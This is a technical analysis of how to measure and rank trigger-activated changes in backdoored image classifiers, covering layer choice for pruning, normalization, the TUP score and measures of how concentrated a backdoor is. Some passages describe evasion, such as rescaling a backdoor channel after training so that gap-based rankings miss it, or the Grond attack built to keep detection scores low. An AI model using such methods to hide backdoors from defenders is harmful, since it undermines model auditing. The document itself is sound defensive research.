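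In the BadNets model, the distance between the centers was typically about 1.7 times the sum of the two spreads. The network apparently represents triggered images and clean target images differently even though it puts them in the same class, which suggests that some of its late channels resemble P. The two groups overlap much more under Adap-Blend, so channels like Q may matter more there. This is only indirect evidence, because t-SNE can distort the distances between groups and the index does not identify the channels responsible.

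### Pruning at two different layers

Wang and colleagues tested how much the choice of layer matters when pruning neurons by activation gap, which they measured with a reversed trigger. They began with the second-to-last layer, which is fully connected in all four of their BadNets models.

| Model | Classes | Units in the second-to-last layer | Channels in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|
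| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 512 | 32 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 512 | 128 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 160 | 80 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 4,096 | 512 |

Pruning the YouTube Face model until the attack success rate fell to 1.6% also reduced clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the layer. They argue that because it has only 160 units for 1,283 people, the neurons that respond to the trigger are heavily mixed with those that the network needs for clean faces.

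They then tried other layers and got the best results from pruning the last convolutional layer. This reduced attack success to below 1% in all four models and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8%. It removed at most 8% of the neurons, whereas the second-to-last layer of the traffic-sign model had required pruning close to 30%.

Wang and colleagues don't define a neuron in a convolutional layer, so it is unclear how many channels 8% represents. If they mean a whole channel, 8% is at most two channels in the MNIST model and 40 in the PubFig model. If they mean a single position in a feature map, the PubFig layer has 100,352 neurons (14×14 positions in each of 512 channels), and 8% is about 8,000 neurons, which could be spread across every channel.

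The definition of a neuron also affects their explanation for the YouTube Face result. The last convolutional layer of that model has 80 channels, half as many as the 160 units in the dense layer, yet pruning the convolutional layer did little harm. If a neuron is a channel, the number of units can't fully explain the result.

The network's layout may partly explain this. In the YouTube Face model, the output of the third convolutional layer takes two routes. One goes straight to a dense layer, and the other passes through the fourth and last convolutional layer before reaching another dense layer. The network adds the results to form the 160 units, so each unit combines both routes. Pruning the last convolutional layer leaves the direct route untouched, but the attack still failed, so it must have depended heavily on the other route.

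Wang and colleagues conclude that pruning depends on choosing the right layer and may require trying several. Their experiment supports that advice better than it supports a general rule of pruning the last convolutional layer. ResNet-18 has no dense layer between its last convolutional channels and the final classifier, so they would not face the same choice there.

### The case for the last representation

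*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* argues for measuring the activation difference just before the final linear layer. Channels that respond to the trigger can be anywhere in the network, but their effects pass through the later layers and accumulate in this representation, which directly determines the prediction.

The arithmetic of the final layer supports this argument. A triggered frog becomes an airplane only if the airplane score overtakes the frog score, which requires:

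Σ (weight to airplane − weight to frog) × change in channel > frog's original lead over airplane

The sum runs over all channels. If the frog score was 6 points ahead, the weighted changes must add up to more than 6. A successful attack therefore always produces a measurable change at this point, and the weights show which channels contributed to it. Earlier layers must also change somewhere, but the change can start small and grow through later layers.

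However, the last representation does not show where the network first detects the trigger. One channel in the second stage might detect a patch and pass the signal to 30 channels in the third stage, which then affect 200 in the fourth. Ranking the fourth-stage channels would make the backdoor look widely distributed, although removing the one second-stage channel would stop it. Many weak early responses can also combine in one late channel.

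Removing the highest-ranked channels at the end of the network may therefore be a poor way to remove the backdoor. *Robust Backdoor Removal* tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, choosing channels by its own estimate of how the trigger changes the last representation. Across six attacks, pruning lowered the average attack success rate from 99.71% to 46.02%, and clean accuracy from 93.73% to 90.69%. Retraining the network to classify images correctly despite the same estimated changes lowered attack success to 2.43%. The estimates were evidently good enough to counter the backdoor through retraining, but pruning the top channels left too much of its effect. Pruning by the true activation differences might have worked better.

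Looking at only one layer is also risky. Zheng and colleagues saw channels with extremely high TAC in only some layers of their patch-attacked ResNet-18, so a researcher who examined only one of the other layers could have concluded that no channel stood out. Tajalli and colleagues similarly warn that their final-layer score can make a backdoor look smaller than it is if the most important channel is in another layer.

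To find where the response begins, a researcher can set a highly ranked early channel to zero, run the clean and triggered images again, and check the gaps between their activations in the last representation. If those gaps mostly disappear, they depended on the early channel. If they stay the same, the early channel was probably responding to the patch as an ordinary pattern, or other channels carry the same signal.

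### Comparing gaps from different layers

Raw TAC values depend on the size of the feature map, so they can't be used to rank all the channels in the network together. The table shows this effect in the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 for a shift of 1 at every position and for a change of 8 at a single position.

| Stage | Feature map | Gap for a shift of 1 everywhere | Gap for a change of 8 at one position |
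|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32×32 | 32 | 8 |
| 2 | 16×16 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 8×8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4×4 | 4 | 8 |

A combined list would therefore favor early channels, especially for a trigger such as Blend that covers the whole image.

Dividing each gap by the square root of the number of positions gives the uniform shift a score of 1 in every stage. But the change at a single position scores 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 in the four stages, so the list would favor channels in late stages that respond locally. No correction based only on map size works for both kinds of response.

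Even with a common scale, a combined list would include the same signal repeatedly. If an early channel detects the patch and 30 later channels respond only because of it, all 31 appear in the list. The shortcuts in ResNet-18 worsen this by copying a change from one block to the next.

Zheng and colleagues compare channels only within a layer when they prune by UCLC. Their bound for a channel multiplies a norm of the channel's own weights by the norms of all the layers before it. Channels in the same layer share the product for the earlier layers, so only their own norms affect the order. Across layers, that product can outweigh the channels' own norms. If every layer had a norm of 2, the product would be 2 for channels in the second layer and 512 for channels in the tenth. They therefore compare each channel's own norm with a threshold for its layer, which on CIFAR-10 is the layer's mean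 norm plus three standard deviations.

Applying a separate threshold to the activation gaps in each layer can miss a backdoor that uses a large part of one layer. Suppose the threshold is three standard deviations above the layer's mean, and a share p of the channels all have the same high gap while the rest have a gap of zero. The high channels are then √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean, so they exceed the threshold only if p is below 10%. In a layer of 64 channels, the rule would flag all the high channels if there were six, but none if there were seven.

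A better way to compare channels across the whole network is to remove each one and measure the fall in attack success. A fall of 20 percentage points means the same thing in every layer, regardless of map size or activation scale. This takes much more computation, since ResNet-18 has 3,904 channels in its 17 main convolutional layers and each needs its own test. It can also miss channels that duplicate each other. If either of two channels is enough to keep the attack working, removing one at a time will make both look unimportant. A practical compromise is to rank channels by activation gap within each layer, then test each layer's top five individually and as a group, which takes 85 single-channel tests and 17 group tests.

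## Normalizing the gaps

Ranking channels within a single layer avoids differences in map size, but channels in the same layer can still have very different scales. If one channel's activations usually run from 0 to 60 and another's from 0 to 2, the first will tend to have the larger gap. The next layer may give the first channel tiny weights and the second large ones, so a larger raw gap does not necessarily mean that a channel matters more.

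### The same network with a different ranking

A channel's scale is partly arbitrary because of a property of ReLU. For any positive number c:

ReLU(c × z) = c × ReLU(z)

Multiplying the weights and bias leading into a channel by c makes its activations c times as large on every image. Dividing the next layer's weights for that channel by c then keeps the channel's contribution to that layer unchanged. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states this rescaling for networks with biases and notes that it can apply to all hidden units at once, each with its own factor.

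The simplest case is a channel of the first convolution in a ResNet block. If we multiply its learned batch normalization scale and shift by c and divide the second convolution's weights for that channel by c, the network makes the same predictions on every image, but the channel's gap becomes c times as large.

Suppose the trigger changes channel X's activation by 6 and channel Y's by 2. Rescaling Y with c = 10 raises its gap to 20 and ranks it first, even though the network's output stays the same.

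The shortcut carries the activations of a block's output channels into the next block, so rescaling one of these channels has to include every layer in the stage that writes to it or reads from it. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) notes that neuron-wise rescaling extends to networks with pooling and skip connections. The 512 channels before the final classifier are therefore just as easy to rescale.

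Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested how much rescaling can disrupt the ranking used in variance-based pruning, which keeps the units whose activations vary most. Asiaee took a small CIFAR-10 network with 256 units before the classifier, multiplied each unit by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. This changed the class scores by less than 0.00001. Asiaee then compared the half of the units that the method kept before rescaling with the half it kept afterward, measuring overlap as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two random halves would overlap by about 0.33. The halves chosen by variance overlapped by 0.346, so the method was little better than chance at choosing the same units again. With factors between 0.1 and 10, the overlap was still only 0.371.

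Trained networks do not normally have such extreme scales. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which discourages channels from having huge incoming weights and tiny outgoing ones. Differences in scale apparently did little harm in a ResNet-56 that Asiaee had not rescaled. Pruning half of the final channels by variance left 52.6% accuracy, compared with 53.4% for a score that does not depend on scale. When three-quarters of the channels were kept, variance did slightly better, with 67.2% accuracy against 67.0%.

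However, an attacker can rescale a network after training. Dividing a backdoor channel's activations by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 would move the channel far down a ranking by raw gap without weakening the attack.

### Dividing by the variation on clean images

One remedy is to compare each gap with how much the channel varies anyway:

normalized gap = gap / standard deviation on clean images

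Suppose the standard deviation on clean images is 6 for channel X and 0.2 for channel Y. Dividing each channel's gap by its standard deviation turns X's gap of 6 into 1 and Y's gap of 2 into 10, so Y now ranks above X.

If a channel's clean and triggered values follow normal distributions with the same spread, the normalized gap determines how accurately a threshold on that channel can identify triggered images. The best threshold would be wrong about 31% of the time using X alone, and less than once in a million images using Y alone. Multiplying Y by 10 changes its gap to 20 and its standard deviation to 2, so its normalized gap is still 10.

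The denominator should match the statistic. For a difference of means, it can be the standard deviation of the channel's mean activation across clean images. TAC is a distance between whole maps, so a better denominator is the average L2 distance between the channel's maps for two different clean images. A result of 1 means that adding the trigger changes the map as much as switching to another clean image does on average.

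*BadActs* (2024) detects triggered inputs to text models by comparing each neuron's activation with its mean and standard deviation on clean inputs. An activation counts as abnormal if it is more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean, and an input is suspicious if an unusually large share of its activations are abnormal. Rescaling a neuron would not change whether its activation counts as abnormal, because the activation, mean and standard deviation would all change by the same factor.

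In their second 2022 paper, Zheng and colleagues also use scores that do not depend on scale. The entropy score standardizes each channel first. The batch-normalization score uses standard deviations and squared differences only in ratios, so a common factor cancels.

### Channels that are almost silent on clean images

Dividing by clean variation works badly when that variation is close to zero. Suppose a channel's activation has a standard deviation of 0.001 on clean images, and the trigger changes the activation by only 0.05. The channel's normalized gap is 50, five times that of channel Y. If its activation were zero on every clean image, the normalized gap would be infinite.

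Simply excluding such channels would be a mistake, because Liu and colleagues found backdoor neurons that were dormant on clean images. A dormant patch detector with a standard deviation of 0.001 and a gap of 5 would have a normalized gap of 5,000. The channel that barely responds also has a very large normalized gap.

It also depends heavily on the sample of clean images. If a channel has a value of 1 on one clean image in 1,000 and 0 on the rest, its true standard deviation is about 0.03. But a sample of 100 clean images has a 90% chance of containing none that activate the channel, in which case the measured standard deviation is zero.

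Adding a constant to the denominator keeps the ratio finite. With a constant of 0.1, channel Y scores 2/0.3, or about 6.7, while the nearly silent channel, with its gap of 0.05, scores about 0.5. But the constant makes the score depend on scale again. Multiplying the nearly silent channel's activations by 100 would raise its gap to 5 and its standard deviation to 0.1, for a score of 25.

Measuring before ReLU is often a better solution, because a silent channel usually still varies below zero there. Suppose a channel's clean values before ReLU have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger raises them all by 5. The normalized gap before ReLU is 5. After ReLU, the average gap is about 2, but the clean standard deviation is only about 0.014, so the normalized gap is about 140. However, measurements before ReLU include changes that ReLU then removes.

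Another option is to calculate the standard deviation over clean and triggered images together. If half of the images carry the trigger and the spread is the same in both halves, a clean ratio of r becomes:

r / √(1 + r²/4)

The order stays the same, but no score can exceed 2. Channels X and Y score 0.89 and 1.96. The nearly silent channel and the dormant patch detector both score almost exactly 2. Neither can therefore dominate a total, but the score no longer separates them well.

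### Weighting by the outgoing weights

A gap of 0.05 does not prove that a channel is harmless, because the next layer might multiply it by a very large weight. The outgoing weights provide a direct check:

weighted gap = gap × L2 norm of the channel's outgoing weights

Rescaling multiplies the gap by c and divides the norm by c, so the product stays the same. Asiaee uses the same principle for pruning, multiplying a unit's variance by the squared norm of its outgoing weights. In the tests with random rescaling, selecting units by this score gave exactly the same set every time.

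The weighted gap also helps tell silent channels apart. If the two channels in the example both have outgoing weights with a norm of 0.5, the dormant patch detector scores 2.5 and the channel that barely responds scores 0.025.

A norm can still overstate a channel's influence. If a final channel has a weight of 0.5 to each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the norm is about 1.6, but an increase in the channel's activation raises every class score equally and can't change the prediction. Subtracting the channel's average weight from its ten weights before calculating the norm corrects this. Within a block, the calculation should include the batch normalization that follows the second convolution, because it also scales the change.

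*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* passes the average signed changes through the actual weights of the final layer. This also cancels each channel's scale and, unlike a norm, keeps the direction of the effect on each class.

### Standardizing within a layer

Standardizing within a layer means subtracting the layer's mean gap from each gap and dividing by the standard deviation of the layer's gaps. This puts layers with different typical gaps on a common scale, but it can't change the order of channels within a layer, because every channel in the layer uses the same mean and standard deviation.

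It also offers no protection against rescaling. Suppose that in a layer of 64 channels, a backdoor channel has a gap of 5, a second channel has a gap of 1, and the rest have gaps of zero. The backdoor channel is then 7.8 standard deviations above the mean. If someone rescales the second channel by 100, the layer's standard deviation rises, and the backdoor channel is only 0.27 standard deviations above the mean, even though its gap is still 5.

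The width of a layer also limits the scores. The most extreme score possible in a layer of n channels is √(n − 1), which is 7.9 for 64 channels and 22.6 for 512. In a list that combines standardized gaps from several layers, channels in wide layers can therefore reach more extreme scores than channels in narrow ones.

### Comparing with a benign model

The corrections so far don't separate the backdoor from an ordinary response to the trigger. To do that, a researcher can measure the gap in a benign reference model, then subtract it from the backdoored model's gap or divide the backdoored model's gap by it.

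*UNIT* (2024) gives evidence that comparing activations on clean and triggered images is useful. For selected neurons, the distributions of activations on 1,000 images of each kind were indistinguishable in a clean model but far apart in backdoored ones.

Subtracting the benign gap keeps the original units and gives the backdoored model's extra response, which can be negative. Dividing by the benign gap gives a multiple, which becomes huge when that gap is close to zero. Rescaling a channel in the backdoored model changes both results, because the benign gap stays the same. The next table adds invented benign gaps of 3 for channel X and 0.5 for channel Y, and an outgoing-weight norm of 0.5 for both channels.

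| Score | X | Y | Y after rescaling by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Gap divided by clean standard deviation | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Gap multiplied by outgoing norm | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap minus benign gap | 3 | 1.5 | 19.5 |
| Gap divided by benign gap | 2 | 4 | 40 |

Only the scores that use the clean standard deviation or the outgoing norm are unchanged by the rescaling. Y ranks first under the clean standard deviation because it is much better for telling triggered images from clean ones, while X ranks first under the outgoing norm because it passes a larger change to the next layer. Invariance to the rescaling therefore isn't enough to choose between the two scores.

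A researcher can divide each gap by the standard deviation of the clean activations in the same network before comparing the gaps with those in the benign model. This cancels the factor c, so rescaling doesn't affect the comparison.

Pairing the channels is a harder problem. Two separately trained networks do not necessarily represent the same feature in the same channel, and reordering the benign model's channels, along with the weights applied to them, leaves its predictions unchanged. Suppose two backdoored channels have gaps of 6 and 4, and the benign channels with the same indices have gaps of 3 and 1. The ratios are 2 and 4, so the second channel ranks first. If the benign channels were in the opposite order, the ratios would be 6 and 1.3, and the first channel would rank first.

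Channel-by-channel comparison is most reliable when the attacker made the backdoored network by modifying the benign one, because most channels then still correspond. For separately trained networks, a researcher could match channels by how similarly they respond to clean images. They could also compare each channel's gap in the backdoored network with the range of gaps in the same layer of the benign network, which doesn't require matching channels.

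### The TAC-UCLC Product

Tajalli and colleagues combine a benign comparison with UCLC in the TAC-UCLC Product, or TUP. For each channel in the final convolutional layer:

TUP = (TAC in the backdoored model / TAC in the benign model) × UCLC

They introduce it to find channels that both respond to the trigger and influence later layers. They use the ratio because a trigger that changes the image a lot will move the activations in any network. They describe UCLC as an estimate of a channel's "downstream influence".

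UCLC, however, does not measure how strongly a channel affects the prediction, because Zheng and colleagues calculate it only from the weights leading into the channel and those of the earlier layers. Setting all of a final channel's weights in the classifier to zero would stop it from influencing any prediction, but its TAC, UCLC and TUP would stay the same.

TUP therefore multiplies two measures of a channel's sensitivity to the input. One is its sensitivity to the actual trigger, relative to a benign model, and the other is its sensitivity to the worst possible change to the image. A high TUP can indicate a backdoor channel, since Zheng and colleagues found that channels with high TAC often have high UCLC too, but TUP doesn't measure whether later layers use the channel.

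Including UCLC also makes the dependence on scale worse. Rescaling a channel in the backdoored model by c multiplies both its TAC and the norm of its incoming weights by c but leaves the benign TAC unchanged, so TUP grows by a factor of c². Replacing UCLC with the norm of the outgoing weights would cancel the scaling factor and better match the stated purpose.

The ratio changes how attacks compare. The table below covers four attacks on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning. One of them, BppAttack, uses a slight coarsening of the image's color values as its trigger.

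| Attack | Total absolute pixel change | Largest TAC | Mean TUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.2 | 3.90 | 16.2 |
| BppAttack | 24.6 | 8.50 | 21.0 |
| WaNet | 46.5 | 10.7 | 9.30 |
| Blend | 230 | 3.05 | 3.68 |

WaNet has the largest TAC but only the third-largest TUP. Across 76 backdoored models, Tajalli and colleagues find that attacks with a smaller total pixel change tend to have a higher TUP (the correlation's 95% confidence interval is −0.80 to −0.47).

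They take such negative correlations as evidence of a trade-off, in which attacks that are hard to see in the image are often conspicuous inside the network. Xu, Liu, Koffas and Picek suggest in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that this may happen because an attack that changes the pixels less needs more influential features to succeed. But the formula itself could produce some of the correlation, because larger pixel changes probably raise TAC in the benign model, and dividing by that larger number lowers TUP. Repeating the analysis without the benign denominator would help separate the two explanations.

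A similar problem affects Grond, which Xu, Liu, Koffas and Picek designed to leave little trace in the weights. During training, it repeatedly prunes channels with high Lipschitz bounds. Across 15 training runs, its mean TUP was between 1.68 and 1.87, while the lowest value among 28 models with other attacks was 3.61, but its TAC values overlapped with theirs. TUP includes UCLC as a factor, and Grond is designed to keep UCLC low, so its low TUP is partly built in and does not by itself show a weak response to the trigger.

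Averaging over the layer can also hide a backdoor concentrated in a few channels. A layer with one channel at 5,000 and 511 channels at 0.5 has a mean of about 10.3, the same as a layer where every channel is at 10.3. This happens with DFBA, an attack that writes a backdoor directly into one channel per layer. Its largest TAC on CIFAR-10 is 413, far above that of any other attack in the benchmark, but its mean TUP is 10.2, below that of BadNets. Tajalli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also plot TUP for individual channels.

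### Stability across seeds and target classes

To see whether their measurements depend on a particular training run, Tajalli and colleagues retrained the BadNets, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack models on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning. They used five random seeds in total, and then two target classes besides the original. They also retrained the benign reference models with the same seeds.

For each attack, they calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) over the seeds and reported the median. They also compared the order of the four attacks between runs using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Four attacks form six pairs, so swapping two adjacent attacks lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.67.

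| Measure | Median coefficient of variation over seeds | Rank correlation over seeds | Rank correlation over target classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 16.5% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| UCLC | 16.6% | −0.07 | 0.33 |
| TUP | 6.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TUP ranked the four attacks in the same order for every seed and target class, even though WaNet's attack success rate varied from 63.6% to 99.8%. WaNet's TUP was 5.5 and 6.6 in the two runs where its backdoor was weaker, compared with 8.9 to 9.6 in the others, so some of the variation reflects real differences between the trained backdoors.

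TUP's stability may come from averaging over channels rather than from the benign comparison. TUP is a mean over the final convolutional layer's channels, whereas the reported TAC is the largest value in that layer and the reported UCLC is the largest in the whole network. A maximum depends on one channel, so it lacks the smoothing that averaging provides. If the 512 channels each varied independently by 50% from run to run, their mean would vary by only about 2%. Real channels are not independent, so the benefit would be smaller, but averaging alone might account for the drop from 16.5% to 6.9%.

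The high variation of UCLC supports the same conclusion. If TAC and UCLC varied independently by about 16.5% each, the product of the two maxima would vary by about 23%, and dividing by a benign TAC would normally add more. Some of the variation could cancel because the benign models share the seeds. A fair test would compare the mean TAC with the mean TUP and the largest TAC with the largest TUP. The benchmark stores the activation changes from its models, so this comparison should be straightforward.

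The correlations also concern the order of four attacks, not the order of channels inside a network. Channel 17 under one seed has no connection with channel 17 under another, so a perfect correlation between attack orders doesn't mean TUP identifies the same kind of channel each time. Testing that would require matching channels between runs, or checking whether removing the top-ranked channels lowers the attack success rate by a similar amount in every run.

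## Measuring how steeply the gaps fall off

After choosing a statistic, a layer and a normalization, a researcher can rank that layer's channels by their activation gaps. Papers often say that a few channels stand out. Quantifying this requires a measure of how steeply the gaps fall off, and reasonable measures can differ by a factor of more than 70 on the same list.

### A worked profile

Suppose a layer of 512 channels has these invented gaps:

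| Rank | Gap of each channel | Sum of gaps | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| 6 to 55 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 to 512 | 0.1 | 45.7 | 4.57 |
| All 512 | | 145.7 | 554.57 |

The simplest description is a sorted plot, with rank on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis. On an ordinary scale, this profile falls sharply after the fifth channel, and the gaps for the last 457 channels appear to be zero. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the gap by ten, the two drops have the same height. Both plots make it easy to miss that the gaps of the 457 weakest channels add up to nearly as much as those of the top five.

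The cumulative share makes this visible:

share of the top k channels = sum of the k largest gaps / sum of all gaps

The count for a given share is the smallest k for which the k largest gaps add up to at least that share of the total. Half of the total is 72.85. The top five channels contribute 50 and 23 of the middle channels contribute the rest, so the count is 28. For 90%, the target is 131.13. The top 55 channels contribute 100, and the remaining 31.13 requires 312 channels with gaps of 0.1, so the count is 367.

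Squaring the gaps first gives a very different answer, 5 channels, because the top five supply 500 and the 90% target is 499.1. Raising the target to 91% would double the count to 10. If all 512 gaps were equal, both methods would need 461 channels to reach 90%.

### Gaps or squared gaps

The choice between the two depends on whether small changes add up or cancel. Suppose the gaps are changes in the pooled activations before the final linear layer, and every channel's weight to the target class is 1 or −1. If every change raises the target's score, the three groups contribute 50, 50 and 45.7, as in the column of summed gaps, so the weak channels together matter almost as much as the strong ones.

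If the signs are random, most of the small changes cancel. The typical size of a sum of N changes of size g with random signs is g√N, which gives 22.4 for the top group, 7.1 for the middle group and 2.1 for the 457 weak channels. Squaring these numbers gives 500, 50 and 4.57, the values in the column of summed squares. A real backdoor probably falls between the aligned and random cases, because training aligns the channels that the attack uses, while incidental responses can raise or lower the score. A researcher who has the final layer's weights can calculate the contributions directly, without assuming either case.

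Squares also have a geometric meaning. For a single image, the squared L2 distances of all the channels add up to the squared L2 distance between the layer's complete clean and triggered outputs. TAC averages each channel's distance over images before the squaring, so the relation is exact only if each channel's distance is the same on every image.

### Subtracting a background

Gaps of 0.1 make up much of the count of 367, and they may have nothing to do with the backdoor, since a trigger also changes the activations of a network without one. One correction is to subtract a background value from every gap and set negative results to zero.

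| Background subtracted | Channels for 90% of the summed gaps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 367 |
| 0.05 | 272 |
| 0.1 | 45 |
| 0.2 | 44 |

The count falls by a factor of eight once the subtraction removes the weak group completely, and hardly changes after that. The count computed from squared gaps is 5 in every row.

The median gap in the layer can serve as the background if most of the layer's channels take no part in the backdoor. If a backdoor shifted the activations of all 512 channels by 3, subtracting the median would leave a gap of zero in every channel. Using the median gap in a benign reference model, measured on the same triggered images, avoids this problem as long as the two networks' activations have comparable scales.

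### The participation ratio

The participation ratio describes the whole profile without a cutoff such as 90%:

participation ratio = (sum of gaps)² / sum of squared gaps

If k channels have the same gap g and the rest have none, the ratio is (kg)²/(kg²) = k, so it acts as an effective number of channels. It ranges from 1, when only one channel has a gap, to n, the number of channels in the layer. It also equals n/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Multiplying every gap by the same factor doesn't change it, but rescaling a single channel does.

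For the worked profile, the participation ratio is 145.7²/554.57, or about 38. Subtracting the background of 0.1 from every gap lowers it to about 17. Neither number matches the size of a group in the profile, which has 5 strong channels and 50 moderate ones. The ratio is also about 38 for a layer with one gap of 96 and 511 gaps of 1, and for a layer in which 38 channels have equal gaps and the others have none.

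The next table compares the worked profile with three others. In the smooth profile, the channel at rank r has a gap of 10/r. In the single-channel profile, one channel has a gap of 413 and every other channel has an invented gap of 0.5. The 413 is the largest TAC that Tajalli and colleagues measured for DFBA on CIFAR-10.

| Profile | Channels for 50% of gaps | Channels for 90% of gaps | Channels for 90% of squares | Participation ratio |
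|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked | 28 | 367 | 5 | 38 |
| Smooth | 17 | 259 | 6 | 28 |
| Single channel | 1 | 379 | 1 | 2.6 |
| All equal | 256 | 461 | 461 | 512 |

The single-channel profile looks more spread out than the worked one because it takes more channels to reach 90% of its summed gaps, even though its top gap is 826 times as large as any other. This count is therefore a poor measure of concentration unless the researcher first subtracts a background. The worked and smooth profiles have similar numbers, even though the worked profile has two sharp drops and the smooth one has no natural place to stop counting, so the sorted plot is worth publishing along with the numbers.

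### Top-K means and outlier thresholds

The top-K mean, which is the average of the K largest gaps, is 10 for the worked profile if K is 2 or 5, 5.5 if K is 10, and 1.8 if K is 55. It measures how large the top gaps are, not how steeply the gaps fall off, so a layer with 512 gaps of 10 would also have a top-2 mean of 10. Dividing the top-K mean by the layer's mean gap gives a measure of steepness. For K = 2, this ratio is about 35 for the worked profile and 1 for a flat one.

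An outlier threshold counts the channels that are unusually far from the rest. The worked profile has a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 1.00, so a threshold three standard deviations above the mean is about 3.3 and flags the top five channels. But the strong channels raise both the mean and the standard deviation, which makes the threshold less sensitive.

A more robust rule uses the median and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the gaps from their median. Researchers usually multiply this deviation by 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. The rule fails on the worked profile because more than half of the gaps are exactly 0.1, which makes the deviation zero. If the 457 weak gaps were spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.15, a threshold three scaled deviations above the median would be about 0.23 and would flag all 55 stronger channels. The two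 thresholds differ by a factor of 11, and each picks out a real group. Neither gives the flagged channels' share of the response, which has to come from the cumulative share.

### The few-channels hypothesis

In *Randomized Channel Shuffling*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed a general hypothesis that backdoors are concentrated, meaning that a network encodes a trigger in only a few channels but needs many to encode the features of clean images.

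To test this, they defined a channel's activation level as the average magnitude of the numbers in its feature map. They counted a channel as activated if its level was above 20% of the highest in its layer. In the second-to-last layer of a network with a BadNets backdoor, only one channel passed this threshold on triggered images, while the levels on clean images were much more even. The contrast was similar for WaNet and for a clean-label attack, which poisons images of the target class without changing their labels. The contrast was clearer in later layers.

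These levels are not activation gaps, and the threshold depends on the strongest channel. Suppose all 64 channels of a layer have a level of 1 on a clean image, and the trigger raises one to 11 and the other 63 to 2. The threshold on the triggered image is 2.2, so only one channel counts as activated, even though the other 63 have a combined gap of 63, compared with 10 for the strongest. The measurement is good evidence that one channel dominated the layer on triggered images, but weaker evidence that the trigger did not change the other channels.

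They also retrained backdoored networks for five passes over 10% of the original training set, shuffling the order of the channels at every step. The shuffling should most disrupt features that depend on a particular combination of channels.

| Attack, dataset and network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 91.4% | 16.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
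| BadNets, CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 85.7% | 45.4% | 99.9% | 95.4% |
| BadNets, GTSRB, ResNet-20 | 98.5% | 25.9% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Clean-label, CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 83.3% | 14.4% | 90.1% | 99.2% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.1% | 10.2% | 99.2% | 97.9% |

Cai and colleagues take the surviving attacks as support for their hypothesis. But the WaNet result is close to the 10% clean accuracy and 100% attack success that a network would get by assigning every CIFAR-10 image to the target class. The AlexNet and traffic-sign networks are better evidence because they still classified far more clean images correctly than such a network would.

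Even there, the networks could relearn the trigger from the poisoned training set. Cai and colleagues cite earlier findings that triggers act as shortcuts, which networks learn more easily than ordinary image features. The attack might therefore have survived because the trigger is easy to learn, regardless of how many channels it uses.

They also built a detector based on the hypothesis. It shuffles channels in up to four of the last convolutional layers and looks for a class whose images are affected abnormally, using the median absolute deviation to compare classes rather than channels. For seven combinations of attack, dataset and network, each with 25 backdoored and 25 benign models, its area under the ROC curve was between 0.880 and 1.000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detector clearly found a real difference between the target class and the others, but we can't tell from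 a class-level difference how many channels cause it.

Not every backdoor is carried by a single neuron. *FaceHack* (2020) used facial characteristics such as a smile, arched eyebrows or the effect of a makeup filter as triggers for face-recognition networks. Its plots of the second-to-last layer show several neurons with peak activations. It concludes that ABS, a detector that looks for backdoors encoded in one neuron, would miss these attacks.

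Several peaks are still consistent with "a few channels". They also don't show that the attack needs all of those neurons, since some may duplicate others or be active on ordinary images of the target person.

### Published TAC profiles

The most direct published evidence comes from Xu, Liu, Koffas and Picek, who plot the TAC of 512 channels for many attacks, first by channel index and then sorted by TAC. They use the L2 formula of Zheng and colleagues and average over "a few" benign images. The plot for their own attack, Grond, covers what they call the fourth layer of ResNet-18, just before the classification head. This is presumably the last of the network's four stages, since only that stage has 512 channels.

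They report that TAC is much higher in backdoored models than in benign ones, and their sorted plots show prominent channels for the existing attacks but not for Grond. They describe the falloff from these plots and do not give a cumulative share, a participation ratio or a number of prominent channels. The plots are good evidence that the top channels stand out, but they do not show how much of the response the other channels hold. A cliff can be visible on an ordinary scale even when the channels above it hold a minority of the summed gaps, as in the worked profile, where the five channels above the cliff hold only 34%.

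Xu, Liu, Koffas and Picek also sorted 512 channels by how much their weights changed under FT-SAM, a fine-tuning defense that reduces unusually large weights. For BadNets, a few channels changed far more than the rest, while for Grond the changes were smaller and no such group appeared. FT-SAM does not need the real trigger, so this result supports the contrast between the two attacks without relying on TAC. However, the weights that FT-SAM changed may not be the ones that carry the backdoor.

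In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) suspected that a defender can more easily pick the poisoned images out of a training set if the trained network responds strongly to the trigger. They measured the strength of the response by the mean of the two largest TAC values (the top-K mean with K = 2) in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the images poisoned.

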